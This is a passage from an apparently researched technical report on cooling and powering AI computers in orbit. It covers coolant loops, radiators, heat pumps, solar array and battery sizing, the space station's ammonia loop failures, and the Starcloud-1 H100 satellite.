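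The computer could be spread out too. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels. Each panel has solar cells on the front, its own computing hardware, and a back face that radiates about 370 watts per square meter at 20 to 30 °C. A vapor chamber (a flat heat pipe) spreads the heat within each panel, so the satellite needs no coolant pumps. The radiator is cooler than one with pumped coolant, so it needs more area, but the solar array needs that much area anyway.

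The panels still have to shed the heat from sunlight that the solar cells don't convert. The vapor chamber also works less well as it gets larger, which limits panel size. And the layout doesn't suit an NVL72, whose 72 GPUs have to sit close together to work as one machine.

Loop heat pipes carry more heat than ordinary heat pipes. They have a fine-pored wick only at the hot end, and separate smooth pipes carry the vapor out and the liquid back. The fine pores pull the liquid harder than grooves do, and the liquid doesn't have to flow through a wick along the whole length. A single loop can move from a few hundred watts to a kilowatt or two over several meters, and its thin lines can bend across the hinge of a folding radiator. Advanced Cooling Technologies' *Spacecraft Thermal Control* recommends loops filled with ammonia or propylene where ordinary heat pipes can't carry enough heat. A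 100-kilowatt rack would still need dozens of loops.

A single-phase pumped loop, in which the coolant stays liquid, scales up more easily. With bigger pumps and wider tubes, the heat it can carry rises from a few hundred watts to the tens of kilowatts typical of the space station's ammonia loops. It works in orbit much as it does on the ground. The main difference is that bubbles don't rise to a high point where they can be vented. They drift with the flow and can collect in a pump, so engineers fill the loop carefully and add a flexible reservoir to keep it under pressure as the liquid expands and contracts.

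A pump can wear out, and one hole can empty a coolant loop. Turyshev gives the chance that a radiator completes its mission without a puncture as e^(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the exposed area and T is the mission's length in years. If the expected number of punctures, φAT, is one, the chance of having none is 37%. Large radiators therefore need separate sections, with valves to isolate a damaged one.

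Kyber Galaxy relies on a liquid loop, and TechSpot (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI1 satellite has redundant pumping loops.

In a two-phase pumped loop, the coolant boils in the cold plates and condenses in the radiator. Boiling absorbs far more heat than warming. A kilogram of ammonia absorbs about 1,050 kilojoules as it boils at 50 °C, while a kilogram of Nvidia's mixture absorbs about 39 kilojoules as it warms by ten degrees. Even if only half the ammonia boils, the pump moves less than a tenth as much fluid for the same heat. The fluid also boils and condenses at nearly constant temperature, so the whole radiator can run close to the temperature of its hottest part.

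Weightlessness makes such a loop harder to control, because vapor and liquid don't separate by weight. The tracker of AMS-02, a cosmic-ray detector on the space station, has a two-phase loop filled with carbon dioxide. *Development of a Thermal Control System with Mechanically Pumped CO2 Two-Phase Loops* (2013) describes its accumulator, a steel vessel that sets the loop's pressure and with it the boiling temperature. A wick inside holds the liquid in place. Electric heaters raise the pressure, and small solid-state coolers lower it. But the tracker gives off only about 150 watts, so its loop is not evidence that the method works for a rack.

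JPL's *Two-Phase Thermal Control Technology for Small Spacecraft Exploration* describes a ground test of a two-phase loop with its radiator in a vacuum chamber. The temperature of the boiling section barely changed as the heat load varied, which would suit GPUs, whose power draw fluctuates. But the loop was stable only within certain limits, and outside them it either dried out or flooded. A cold plate that dries out stops cooling almost at once, and a GPU can overheat within seconds. Turyshev also expects two-phase loops to make a satellite more complex and its faults harder to manage. For a first satellite with this much heat, single-phase liquid looks like the safer choice.

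### Which fluid?

| Fluid | Freezing point | Main hazard | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | −78 °C | Toxic | Heat pipes and all kinds of loop |
| Water | 0 °C | Bursts pipes when it freezes | Single-phase loops, hot heat pipes |
| Water with 25% propylene glycol | about −10 °C | Low toxicity | Single-phase loops |
| Propylene | −185 °C | Flammable | Loop heat pipes |
| Carbon dioxide | −57 °C under pressure | High pressure, suffocation in closed rooms | Two-phase loops below 31 °C |
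| Isopentane | −160 °C | Flammable | Heat pumps |

Ammonia can boil in a 45 °C cold plate, but carbon dioxide can't, because it has no separate liquid and vapor phases above 31 °C. *Loop Heat Pipe Radiator Trade Study for the 300-550K Temperature Range* (2005) found that ammonia was the better fluid below 350 K (77 °C) and that water was the best at the hot end of the range.

Ammonia's toxicity is a serious concern on a crewed station, but on a satellite without a crew it matters mostly to the people who fill the loop before launch. Corrosion may be a bigger problem, because data center cold plates are usually copper, which ammonia attacks if it contains a trace of moisture. The builder could redesign the cold plates, or keep Nvidia's water mixture around the chips and pass its heat to a separate ammonia loop for the radiator. The heat exchanger between the two loops would make the radiator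 run a few degrees cooler, and a five-degree drop would require about 7% more radiator area.

The coolant could freeze when the computer stops producing heat. The edge-on radiator from the earlier example would cool toward −88 °C, cold enough to freeze even ammonia. Turning the panel to face the Sun would warm it to only about −24 °C if both faces radiate and the coating absorbs 20% of the sunlight. Ammonia would stay liquid at that temperature, but Nvidia's mixture wouldn't. The tether design relies on continuous sunlight, with help from Earth's warmth, to keep its water from freezing. That works while the computers are running, or if the coating is dark enough to absorb much more of the sunlight. Otherwise the satellite needs heaters and enough power to run them during a fault.

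### Pumping heat uphill

A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, can make the radiator hotter than the chip. A fluid boils as it absorbs heat, and a compressor squeezes the vapor so that it condenses at a higher temperature in the radiator. The liquid then passes through a valve, which lowers its pressure and temperature, and the cycle repeats.

The coefficient of performance (COP) of a heat pump is the heat it removes divided by the work its compressor puts in. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit of T(cold) ÷ (T(hot) − T(cold)), with temperatures in kelvins. Lifting heat from 45 to 90 °C gives a limit of 318 ÷ 45 = 7.1. A pump that reaches half of that has a COP of about 3.5, so each kilowatt of computer heat takes 283 watts of compressor power, which the radiator also has to shed.

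At 90 °C, the example radiator sheds 828 watts per square meter of radiating area, compared with 463 at 45 °C. It must shed 28% more power at the higher temperature, 1,283 watts instead of 1,000, but needs only 1.55 square meters instead of 2.16. That reduces the area by 28%, or by 24% if the radiator absorbs no heat from its surroundings.

A heat pump makes little sense for a satellite with room to unfold its radiators. With both faces radiating, the pump saves about 0.3 square meters of radiator per kilowatt of heat, but at Cavalier's ratio of solar panel area to power, the extra 283 watts it needs take about 0.9 square meters of solar array. The pump also adds mass. Van Gerner and colleagues count 25 kilograms of solar panels and batteries per kilowatt, and 6.6 kilograms per square meter for a traditional radiator, so the pump saves two kilograms of radiator and adds seven kilograms of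 power supply, not counting the compressor. Their power figure comes from an older source, but it would have to fall to about 7 kilograms per kilowatt for the added power supply to weigh no more than the radiator saved.

An inefficient heat pump can increase the radiator size needed. Raising the radiator's absolute temperature by 1% increases the heat it radiates by about 4%. An ideal pump adds about 1% to the heat load for that temperature rise, but a pump at a quarter of the ideal efficiency adds 4%, which cancels the gain. The break-even efficiency is slightly lower for larger temperature rises. *Assessing the Potential of Heat Pumps to Reduce the Radiator Size* puts it close to 20% of the ideal for rises of up to 40 degrees.

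The same study collected 195 measurements from 22 earlier papers to find out what typical heat pumps achieve. A heat pump with a lift of about 60 degrees and a COP of 2.4 would shrink the radiator by a factor of nearly 1.4. One with a COP near 10 but only a small lift would probably make the radiator larger. All the measurements came from machines built for the ground, and most run cooler at the hot end than a satellite radiator would. The study also looked at commercial Peltier modules, which pump heat electrically without moving parts, and found none good enough.

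Van Gerner and colleagues built and tested a heat pump for this purpose with funding from the European Space Agency (ESA). It raised about five kilowatts of heat from 45 to 100 °C with a coefficient of performance of 2.3, 40% of the ideal. Its three compressors weighed 650 grams each and ran at roughly 180,000 revolutions a minute. Commercial compressors for ten kilowatts weigh about 40 kilograms and vibrate far more. The heat pump's ball bearings would not last long enough for a space mission, and it still needed a liquid reservoir that works in weightlessness. ESA's *Heat pump conceptual study and design* (2017) lists the project as closed in 2016 at technology readiness level 3 of 9, the proof-of-concept stage.

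They had a communications satellite in mind, where the trade makes more sense. Its radiators are fixed to the body, and the rocket's nose cone limits the body's size. Two of its sides also get too much sun to work well as ordinary radiators. Heat pumps help most in such surroundings. On a sunlit face with a solar absorptivity of 0.2, raising the radiator from 45 to 90 °C would save 56% of the area instead of 28%. *Start-Up Characteristics and Gravity Effects Heat Pump Using Advanced Hybrid Loop Technology* (2008) makes a similar case for heat pumps at the Moon's equator, where the hot ground keeps a cool radiator from shedding much heat.

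An AI satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun and unfold them well beyond its body. A heat pump would be worth adding to such a satellite only if the radiators could not be made any larger, or if armor, valves and hinges made them several times as heavy per square meter as a traditional panel.

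## How much power does the hardware need, and how would a satellite supply it?

Nvidia rates the ground version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 at up to 227 kilowatts. To supply that, a satellite would need about 900 square meters of solar array at the output SpaceX gives for its panels. Nearly all of that power would turn into heat, with only a tiny share leaving the satellite as laser light or radio waves. Under the conditions of the one-kilowatt example, radiating the heat would take about 245 square meters of radiator panel. Reducing the computer's power draw would therefore shrink both the array and the radiator.

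### What the hardware draws

The 227 kilowatts is a thermal design power. In its guide to managing data center power, Nvidia defines this as a level for planning cooling and electrical equipment, and warns that it doesn't predict what a given job will draw. The figure applies to MaxP, the highest power setting for the GPUs. A lower setting, MaxQ, caps the GPUs at the power that gives the most useful work per watt. In a third mode, MaxLPS, software also moves unused power from rack to rack. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026), Nvidia's October datasheet puts the rack at 227 kilowatts in MaxP, 187 in MaxQ and 156 in MaxLPS. Server makers plan around the top figure. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, for example, sizes the liquid cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack.

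Published power figures for a single Rubin GPU differ. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet uses 1.8 kilowatts per GPU in some of its performance projections. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia has raised the rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Both numbers may still apply, as two settings of the same chip. Across 72 GPUs, the extra 500 watts comes to 36 kilowatts, close to the 40-kilowatt difference between MaxP and MaxQ. If the two numbers do correspond to those settings, about 60 kilowatts of the rack's power goes to everything other than the GPUs, including CPUs, network switches and power conversion.

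| Hardware | Processors | Power on the ground | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 1 GPU | 1.8–2.3 kW | Nvidia, Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin superchip | 2 GPUs, 1 CPU | about 4–6 kW | Estimate |
| NVL4 | 4 GPUs, 2 CPUs | about 8–13 kW | Estimate |
| NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | 156–227 kW | Voltgrid News |

Nvidia calls a combined Vera Rubin chip a "superchip". The low estimate for its power draw is two GPUs at 1.8 kilowatts each, plus a few hundred watts for the CPU and memory. The high estimate is one thirty-sixth of a rack at full power, or 6.3 kilowatts, which is probably too high because it includes a share of the rack's switches that a small system doesn't need. Doubling both estimates gives the range for the NVL4, which has four GPUs. As a check, 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's guide, gives about 24 kilowatts for a machine with eight Rubin GPUs, so four would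 draw about 12.

If SiliconANGLE read the keynote picture correctly, the Space-1 module has two superchips, the same number of processors as an NVL4. It would then draw an estimated 8 to 13 kilowatts when running as fast as on the ground. By Cottingham's figures, that is at least four times the heat of a typical Earth-observing satellite, so the module would need a spacecraft designed around it. Nvidia could cap the chips well below their ground ratings to fit a smaller craft, but then Nvidia's comparison with the H100 would no longer hold.

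Nvidia has given no power figure for Kyber Galaxy either, as Voltgrid News points out. The system has as many GPUs and CPUs as the ground rack, so the rack's ratings are the best available guide. Even the lowest rating, 156 kilowatts, is slightly more than the 150 kilowatts SpaceX gives for Starmind AI1's solar panels.

### From sunlight to solar array

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun, averaged over the year. (NASA's thermal guidelines use an older measurement of 1,367 watts, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Quartz reports that AI1's panels produce 250 watts per square meter and 150 kilowatts in total. The array therefore covers 150,000 ÷ 250 = 600 square meters, nearly one and a half basketball courts.

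An output of 250 watts per square meter is about 18% of the incoming sunlight, which ordinary silicon cells can manage. Suppose the cells convert 22% of the sunlight in a factory test at 25 °C and cover 93% of the panel, with hinges, wiring and gaps taking up the rest. In orbit they would run at around 55 °C, and silicon loses roughly a third of a percent of its output for each degree of warming, so they would lose about a tenth of their output. The panel would then produce 1,361 × 0.22 × 0.93 × 0.9 = 251 watts per square meter.

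Many satellites use cells that stack several semiconductors, each absorbing a different part of the spectrum. These cells convert about 30% of the sunlight and lose less efficiency when hot, so 150 kilowatts would take about 420 square meters instead of 600. But they cost many times as much per watt, which matters more for a planned fleet of thousands than for a single science mission.

Most of the sunlight that the solar cells don't convert to electricity heats the array, which radiates that heat from its front and back. The satellite's radiator only has to remove the heat that the computer and its power supplies produce as they use the electricity.

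The array also needs a margin for wear. Fast particles damage the cells' crystal structure, and ultraviolet light darkens their covers. If output falls by 2% a year, an array that starts at 150 kilowatts produces about 136 after five years. An array that still produced 150 kilowatts by then would need 664 square meters at launch. Converting the array's voltage to the levels the chips use might waste another 5 to 10%. That power becomes heat inside the satellite, so it adds to the radiator's load as well as the array's.

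SpaceX lists AI1's computing load as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The solar array is also rated at 150 kilowatts, so the peak load would leave nothing for pumps, lasers or thrusters. A battery presumably covers the peaks, unless the array's rating is what remains after the satellite's other needs.

Distributing 150 kilowatts around a satellite at 50 volts takes 3,000 amperes, which requires very thick cables. Raising the voltage to 160, the level of the space station's arrays, cuts the current to about 940 amperes and the heat lost in a given cable to a tenth. But the upper atmosphere contains a thin plasma, a gas of charged particles, which can set off electrical arcs on exposed high-voltage parts. In an interview for *Why Modern AI Racks Would Struggle in Orbit Today* (Sahota, 2026), Brian Sierawski of Vanderbilt University warns that such arcs become a reliability problem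 as power rises, and that particle radiation can destroy power devices.

Sierawski also compares a 120-kilowatt rack with the International Space Station, which generates about that much power and spans 74 by 110 meters, and concludes that a satellite would need "something of that size" to power one rack. This overstates the area needed. Most of that rectangle is empty space or living quarters, and the station's original solar cells are much less efficient than modern ones. The station also spends up to 36 minutes of each 93-minute orbit in shadow, so its arrays must charge batteries while powering everything else. At 250 watts per square meter, 120 kilowatts takes 480 square meters, about 6% of the rectangle. However, all of Nvidia's ratings for the Vera Rubin rack are well above 120 kilowatts.

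Array and radiator areas are both proportional to power. The radiator areas in this table are calculated for the conditions of the one-kilowatt example, and the array areas include no margin for wear, conversion losses or battery charging.

| Electrical load | Solar array | Radiator panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (Space-1 module, estimate) | 40 m² | 11 m² |
| 120 kW (AI1, average) | 480 m² | 130 m² |
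| 156 kW (NVL72, MaxLPS) | 624 m² | 168 m² |
| 187 kW (NVL72, MaxQ) | 748 m² | 202 m² |
| 227 kW (NVL72, MaxP) | 908 m² | 245 m² |

The array is about 3.7 times as large as the radiator in every row. A better solar cell or a cooler radiator would narrow the gap. With a radiator at 20 °C, the ratio would fall to 2.5.

### The eclipse season

A satellite in low orbit can spend up to about 36 minutes of each circuit in Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, avoids most of this. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, which matches Earth's motion around the Sun and keeps the orbit along that line. Particle News reports that Starcloud has chosen this orbit too, at altitudes of roughly 600 to 850 kilometers.

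SpaceX advertises "continuous solar power" for AI1 in a sun-synchronous orbit. Sun-synchronous orbits can cross the equator at any local solar time, and those that cross at noon and midnight enter Earth's shadow on every circuit. Only a dawn-dusk orbit comes close to continuous sunlight, and at 600 kilometers it still passes through Earth's shadow during an eclipse season of about three months a year.

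The season comes from two tilts. Earth's axis leans by 23.4 degrees, and a sun-synchronous orbit at 600 kilometers misses the poles by 7.8 degrees. Near one solstice the two add up, and the beta angle, between the Sun's direction and the orbit's plane, falls to 90 − 23.4 − 7.8 = 58.8 degrees. Near the other solstice they partly cancel. A satellite stays out of shadow only while the sine of the beta angle is greater than R ÷ (R + h), where R is Earth's radius and h is the altitude. At 600 kilometers that means at least 66 degrees. Below that angle, the share of each orbit spent in shadow is:

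share = arccos(√(1 − (R ÷ (R + h))²) ÷ cos β) ÷ 180°

With β at 58.8 degrees, the satellite spends 21% of each orbit in Earth's shadow. An orbit at this altitude takes 97 minutes, so the longest eclipse lasts about 21 minutes.

Higher dawn-dusk orbits have shorter eclipses, lasting at most about 16 minutes at 850 kilometers and 13 at 1,000. Above about 1,400 kilometers, they have none. SpaceX's application covers altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers, so the company could fly some satellites in constant sunlight. But the fast particles that damage solar cells and upset chips become much more common above about 1,000 kilometers, and rockets have to do more work to reach these heights. Dead satellites also stay up there for centuries or longer, whereas drag brings them down much sooner at 500 kilometers.

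### Batteries or throttling

Running 120 kilowatts through a 21-minute eclipse takes 120 × 21 ÷ 60 = 42 kilowatt-hours. The battery has to be larger than that because lithium-ion cells last longer if they never discharge fully, and at about 15 orbits a day, a satellite goes through some 1,400 eclipses in a season and 7,000 in five years. If each eclipse uses half the battery's capacity and 5% of that energy is lost during discharge, the satellite needs a battery of about 88 kilowatt-hours, similar to that of a large electric car.

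At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, including the casing and electronics, the battery would weigh about 590 kilograms. That is more than the computer, Kyber Galaxy, which weighs about half a metric ton according to a Reuters report cited by Voltgrid News. SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton. If that figure refers to peak power, the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons, and the battery would account for more than a quarter of that.

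The array also has to recharge the battery in the 76 minutes of sunlight that remain. If charging and discharging together waste a tenth of the energy, this takes 37 kilowatts on top of the 120 for the computer. The total of 157 kilowatts is more than AI1's panels produce even when new.

The operator could throttle the chips in shadow instead. Averaged over the eclipse season, a satellite at 600 kilometers spends about 17% of its time in shadow. Stopping all computing then would reduce a year's output by about 4%. The pumps, radios and memory that holds the AI model would still need power. If these draw a tenth of the normal load, or 12 kilowatts, the satellite needs a battery of about 60 kilograms. Saving more than half a ton looks worth the lost computing, at least for a large fleet. Satellites spread around the orbit pass through the shadow at different times, so at the worst point of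 the season about a fifth of them would be in shadow at any moment, and the rest could take over their requests.

But throttling could freeze the coolant. At a tenth of the load, a traditional radiator panel of 6.6 kilograms per square meter would cool from 45 °C to −10 °C, roughly the freezing point of Nvidia's mixture, in about 11 minutes. Heat stored in the coolant and the computer would delay freezing, but probably not by enough to rely on for 21 minutes. The builder could add more antifreeze, fit a valve that sends most of the coolant around the radiator, or run some chips on battery power so that they give off heat while doing useful work.

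### Doing more with each watt

A GPU can do more work per watt if it runs below top speed. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage. If a 20% slower clock allows a 10% lower voltage, switching power falls to 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 of its original level. The chip does 80% as many calculations in the same time, so it does about 23% more calculations per watt of switching power.

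The gain in computing per watt is smaller for a whole rack. If the GPUs account for 166 of the 227 kilowatts, the cap reduces their draw to 108 but leaves the other 61 unchanged. The rack then draws 169 kilowatts, 74% as much as before, and does 80% of the computing, a gain of only about 8% per watt. Past a certain point, slowing the chips further lowers the rack's computing per watt, because the CPUs and switches use the same power to support less work.

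Inference can gain more from a power cap. A GPU that is generating text often waits for data from memory, so a slower clock delays it less. If the same cap slowed such a job by only 5%, the rack would do about 28% more work per watt. Nvidia also expects more room for power savings in inference than in training, where the GPUs need more power. SpaceX plans to use its satellites mainly for inference, so a power limit would suit them.

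Nvidia says its power management can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply on the ground. The extra GPUs raise total output only if each one keeps more than 71% of its speed, and the fraction kept can't be worked out from Nvidia's headline numbers. Nvidia's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs and two zettaflops for a 100-megawatt site with MaxLPS. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including the building's overhead, and 50 petaflops per GPU, which is the chip's full rated speed, so the total doesn't account for any slowdown from the power limit.

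Part of the 40% also isn't available to a satellite. Some of it is electricity saved on chillers, which a satellite doesn't have. Some comes from moving power between racks, which works because they don't all peak at once, so a satellite with one rack can't do it. It can still shift power within the rack. Nvidia's datasheet describes hardware that steers power between CPUs, GPUs and switches as demand changes, and capacitors that smooth sudden swings. The capacitors may matter more in orbit, since a solar array can't supply even a brief surge beyond its maximum output, and its voltage collapses if the computer's demand exceeds that maximum.

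For data centers on the ground, Nvidia recommends sizing the cooling next to each rack for MaxP but the building's shared water loop only for MaxQ. A satellite with a single rack has one radiator for both jobs, so its builder has to either size it for the full 227 kilowatts or make sure the computer never stays above a lower limit for long. A limit of 156 kilowatts would save 284 square meters of solar array and 77 square meters of radiator.

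## What has been cooled by radiation in orbit so far?

The largest cooling system in orbit is on the International Space Station. Its main ammonia loops can radiate 70 kilowatts, less than half the heat a Vera Rubin NVL72 gives off at its lowest power rating. Astronauts have had to repair the loops on spacewalks. The first data center GPU in space, aboard the satellite Starcloud-1, could not run continuously because the satellite relied on a melting material to absorb the heat.

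### The space station's ammonia loops

NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) gives design figures for the station's two main cooling loops, though its text dates from their activation in December 2006. Water carries heat from the equipment inside the station to heat exchangers on the outside of the modules, where the heat passes into ammonia, which is too toxic to use inside. Each loop pumps about a kilogram of liquid ammonia per second to a wing of three radiators and can shed 35 kilowatts. The loops run separately, so if one fails, the other keeps working.

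Each of the six radiators unfolds to 23.3 by 3.4 meters and weighs 1.12 metric tons. The pumps, tanks, valves and rotating joints bring the system to about 10 tons, not counting the pipes and heat exchangers. Counting only their own mass, the radiators shed about 10 watts per kilogram, close to the 13 that Forethought uses for radiators of the station's era.

The often-quoted figure of 70 kilowatts excludes the four smaller radiators that cool the batteries and power electronics next to the solar arrays, and a temporary system that cooled the American laboratory until the main loops took over. The areas and heat fluxes below are calculated from NASA's dimensions and ratings.

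| System | Radiators | Panel area | Maximum heat | Heat per m² of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loops | 6 | 475 m² | 70 kW | 147 W |
| Power equipment | 4 | 170 m² | 56 kW | 330 W |
| Temporary laboratory system | 2 | 85 m² | 14 kW | 165 W |

The edge-on panel in the one-kilowatt example sheds 926 watts per square meter, counting both faces, which is six times the rating of the station's main radiators. This is partly because the station's radiators run colder. The main loops deliver ammonia at 2.8 °C, and at full load it returns about seven degrees warmer. The radiators then cool it to as low as −40 °C. A panel at −15 °C, near the middle of that range, emits about 450 watts per square meter from its two faces. The rating is only a third of that, presumably because the radiators have to meet it even when they are absorbing a lot of heat from the Sun, Earth and the station.

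The two smaller systems also show how much a radiator's output depends on its operating conditions. Their radiators have the same dimensions and number of panels, but each radiator that cools power equipment can shed up to 14 kilowatts, while each laboratory radiator had to shed only seven. The laboratory needed some of its water at 4 °C, so its ammonia had to be colder than that, and its radiators could not turn away from the Sun.

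Before the station's main radiators flew, *Predictions of Freeze and Thaw Processes* estimated that their equivalent sink temperature would range from −112 to 116 °C, depending on the orbit and the station's orientation. At the hot end, a panel full of cool ammonia would gain heat instead of losing it. Rotating joints therefore keep the panels edge-on to the Sun in daylight. In Earth's shadow, the joints turn the panels to face Earth, whose infrared keeps the ammonia from freezing.

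Even so, *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System* predicted that the surroundings would stay below ammonia's freezing point for 30 minutes of each orbit. Ammonia shrinks when it freezes and expands when it thaws, so thawing liquid trapped between two frozen plugs can burst a tube. The builders used tubes that can survive freezing, made of Inconel, a strong nickel alloy. Electric heaters protect the pipes elsewhere in the loops.

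The station is better evidence for large radiators than for cooling tightly packed chips. Its main loops collect heat from ten heat exchangers and a similar number of cold plates spread along the structure. The largest cold plate weighs 44 kilograms and removes 694 watts, about the output of one H100. Each of the 72 Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 gives off about three times as much heat. The plate's fins interleave with fins on the box it cools without touching them, and heat crosses between them as radiation.

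### Pumps, valves and leaks

In July 2010, the pump in one of the main loops failed, which halved the station's main cooling capacity. The crew and ground controllers switched off equipment to reduce the heat. *International Space Station's Cooling System* recounts that astronauts then had to replace the pump on spacewalks. The job took three, because a connector on an ammonia line jammed and leaked during the first. The pump comes in a module that weighs 354 kilograms on Earth and includes a valve, sensors and a small reservoir.

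On 9 May 2013, the crew saw white flakes of frozen ammonia drifting away and reported a leak from one of the systems that cool the power equipment. On 11 May, two astronauts replaced the suspected pump box, and the leak stopped.

The next failure came that December, in one of the two main loops. Cx Associates (2014), an engineering firm, attributed it to "a bad control valve". This valve mixes cold ammonia from the radiators with warm ammonia that has bypassed them, and when it malfunctioned, the ammonia became too cold. Cold ammonia can freeze the water in the heat exchangers and burst them, letting ammonia into the cabin, so the system shuts the pump down if the temperature drops too far. The valve is inside the pump module, so astronauts had to replace the whole module, which took two more spacewalks.

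The main loops thus lost two pump modules in their first seven years, an average of one failure per loop. At that rate, a single loop that could not be repaired would have about a 49% chance of lasting five years. With two independent loops, the chance that at least one would last that long is about 74%. Two failures are too few for a precise rate, and stopping the count at the second failure overstates it. NASA also designed the modules to be replaced, whereas a satellite builder could put several pumps in each loop, but relying on one pump with no spare would be risky.

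In 2017, NASA stopped a slow ammonia leak on the station without a spacewalk. It used a gas-detecting instrument on the robotic arm to trace the leak to the plumbing of one main radiator, then closed valves to stop it. An uncrewed satellite could do the same if it had enough sensors to tell which section was leaking.

Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, doesn't expect repair robots for the first few generations of orbital data centers. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, he says the satellites will have to run by themselves for about five years, with backups for critical systems and software that works around failed parts. That approach suits GPUs better than a coolant loop, because the other GPUs can keep working if one fails, while a failed pump can disable every GPU on the loop.

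### Small computers on satellites

Most AI computing in orbit has used little power. Nvidia's Jetson computers, also sold for robots and cameras, are small circuit boards that combine a CPU and a GPU. Orin-generation boards draw about 7 to 60 watts, depending on the model and power setting. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reports that the startup Aethero launched a Jetson in 2025, and the satellite-imaging company Planet has put Jetsons on its Pelican satellites.

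A satellite can cool such a board through its own structure. Heat conducts from the chip through a metal bracket to an outer panel, which radiates it to space. At 20 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat, the panel needs 0.16 square meters to radiate 60 watts, or a square 40 centimeters on a side, and a square 20 centimeters on a side to radiate 15 watts. The satellite needs no pump or unfolding radiator, so these flights don't test either.

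Small computers in orbit, such as Nvidia's Jetsons, can test how well electronics last. *Onboard AI at the Orbital Edge* reviews the four-year mission of STP-H7-CASPR, an experimental AI computer for Earth observation, and lists heat and cold among its challenges. Larger computers have run inside the space station, where general-purpose machines have flown for years, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran ordinary servers there from 2017 to 2019, and the station's water and ammonia loops carried their heat to its radiators. That is closer than any Jetson to the way a satellite would cool a rack, but the servers added little heat to loops that were already cooling the whole station.

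### Starcloud-1

The 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025 with an H100 on board. According to Data Center Frontier, its main aim was to test whether a high-power GPU could work reliably in a vacuum while exposed to particle radiation and repeated heating and cooling.

Its builders submerged the GPU, motherboard and power electronics in a phase change material, which absorbs heat as it melts, just as ice in a cool box stays at 0 °C until all of it has melted. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, an interview about the company, Johnston says, "We can't run that continuously, though." Once the material has melted, its temperature rises again, and the chip has to slow down or stop while the satellite radiates the stored heat and the material solidifies.

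Starcloud hasn't named the material, but if it were paraffin wax, each kilogram would absorb about 200 kilojoules as it melted, so a one-kilowatt load would melt three kilograms in ten minutes. Wax conducts heat poorly, and melted wax doesn't circulate by convection in orbit, so engineers usually add metal fins to spread the heat. The University of Illinois' *Researchers take heat sink experiments to space* describes small-scale tests of wax-filled heat sinks on an orbiting satellite. The wax melts within the electronics' normal temperature range.

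Power also limited how long the chips could run. In MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), Johnston says that Starcloud-1 draws one kilowatt at peak and runs on batteries much of the time. Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's next satellite will generate 100 times as much power, and puts its output at around 8 kilowatts. This implies that Starcloud-1's solar panels generate about 80 watts, far less than its peak draw.

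At 80 watts, the panels can supply a one-kilowatt load for at most 8% of the time. *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in SatNOGS's satellite database, which is run by radio amateurs, lists the satellite as circling Earth about 15.2 times a day, or once every 95 minutes. That allows less than eight minutes of peak load per orbit, minus whatever power the radio and other systems use. The operators could store energy over several orbits for a longer run, but the wax would then have to absorb more heat during that run.

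Starcloud has not published the H100's running hours, power draw or temperatures, and its announced achievements don't require long runs at full power. According to GeekWire, the satellite trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare. NanoGPT's creator, Andrej Karpathy, estimates that the basic Shakespeare version takes about three minutes to train on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Starcloud may have trained a larger version or trained it for longer, but the basic version could be trained with the power available in a single orbit.

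The satellite also ran a model that Google had already trained. It was almost certainly a version of Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download and run, though Johnston and several news outlets call it a version of Gemini, Google's main family. GeekWire names Gemma and reproduces a reply that identifies the model by that name. Starcloud writes "a version of Gemini" on its page about the satellite, but also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the team on using Gemma. The names may have been mixed up because the two families share much of their technology. The choice of model also affects the heat, since a small model can answer a question in seconds on one GPU.

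The satellite has since processed radar images from the satellite company Capella Space. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the H100 had not yet had a fault that required a restart. He also said the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention than the chip. The Next Web reports that one of the satellite's four other Nvidia GPUs, an A6000, failed during launch.

The flight is good evidence that an H100 can survive launch and work in orbit, but almost no evidence about cooling one under continuous full load. The wax evens out the heat, so the satellite's outer surface only has to shed the average. Shedding 80 watts at 45 °C takes less than 0.2 square meters of radiating area, compared with 2.16 for a steady kilowatt. A continuous test would have to run until every temperature stopped rising, with a radiator shedding heat as fast as the chips produced it. Starcloud plans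 to try this on its next satellite with pumped liquid and an unfolding radiator. That radiator was still in ground tests when Johnston spoke to SpaceNews in spring 2026 for *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*.

### From watts to a full rack

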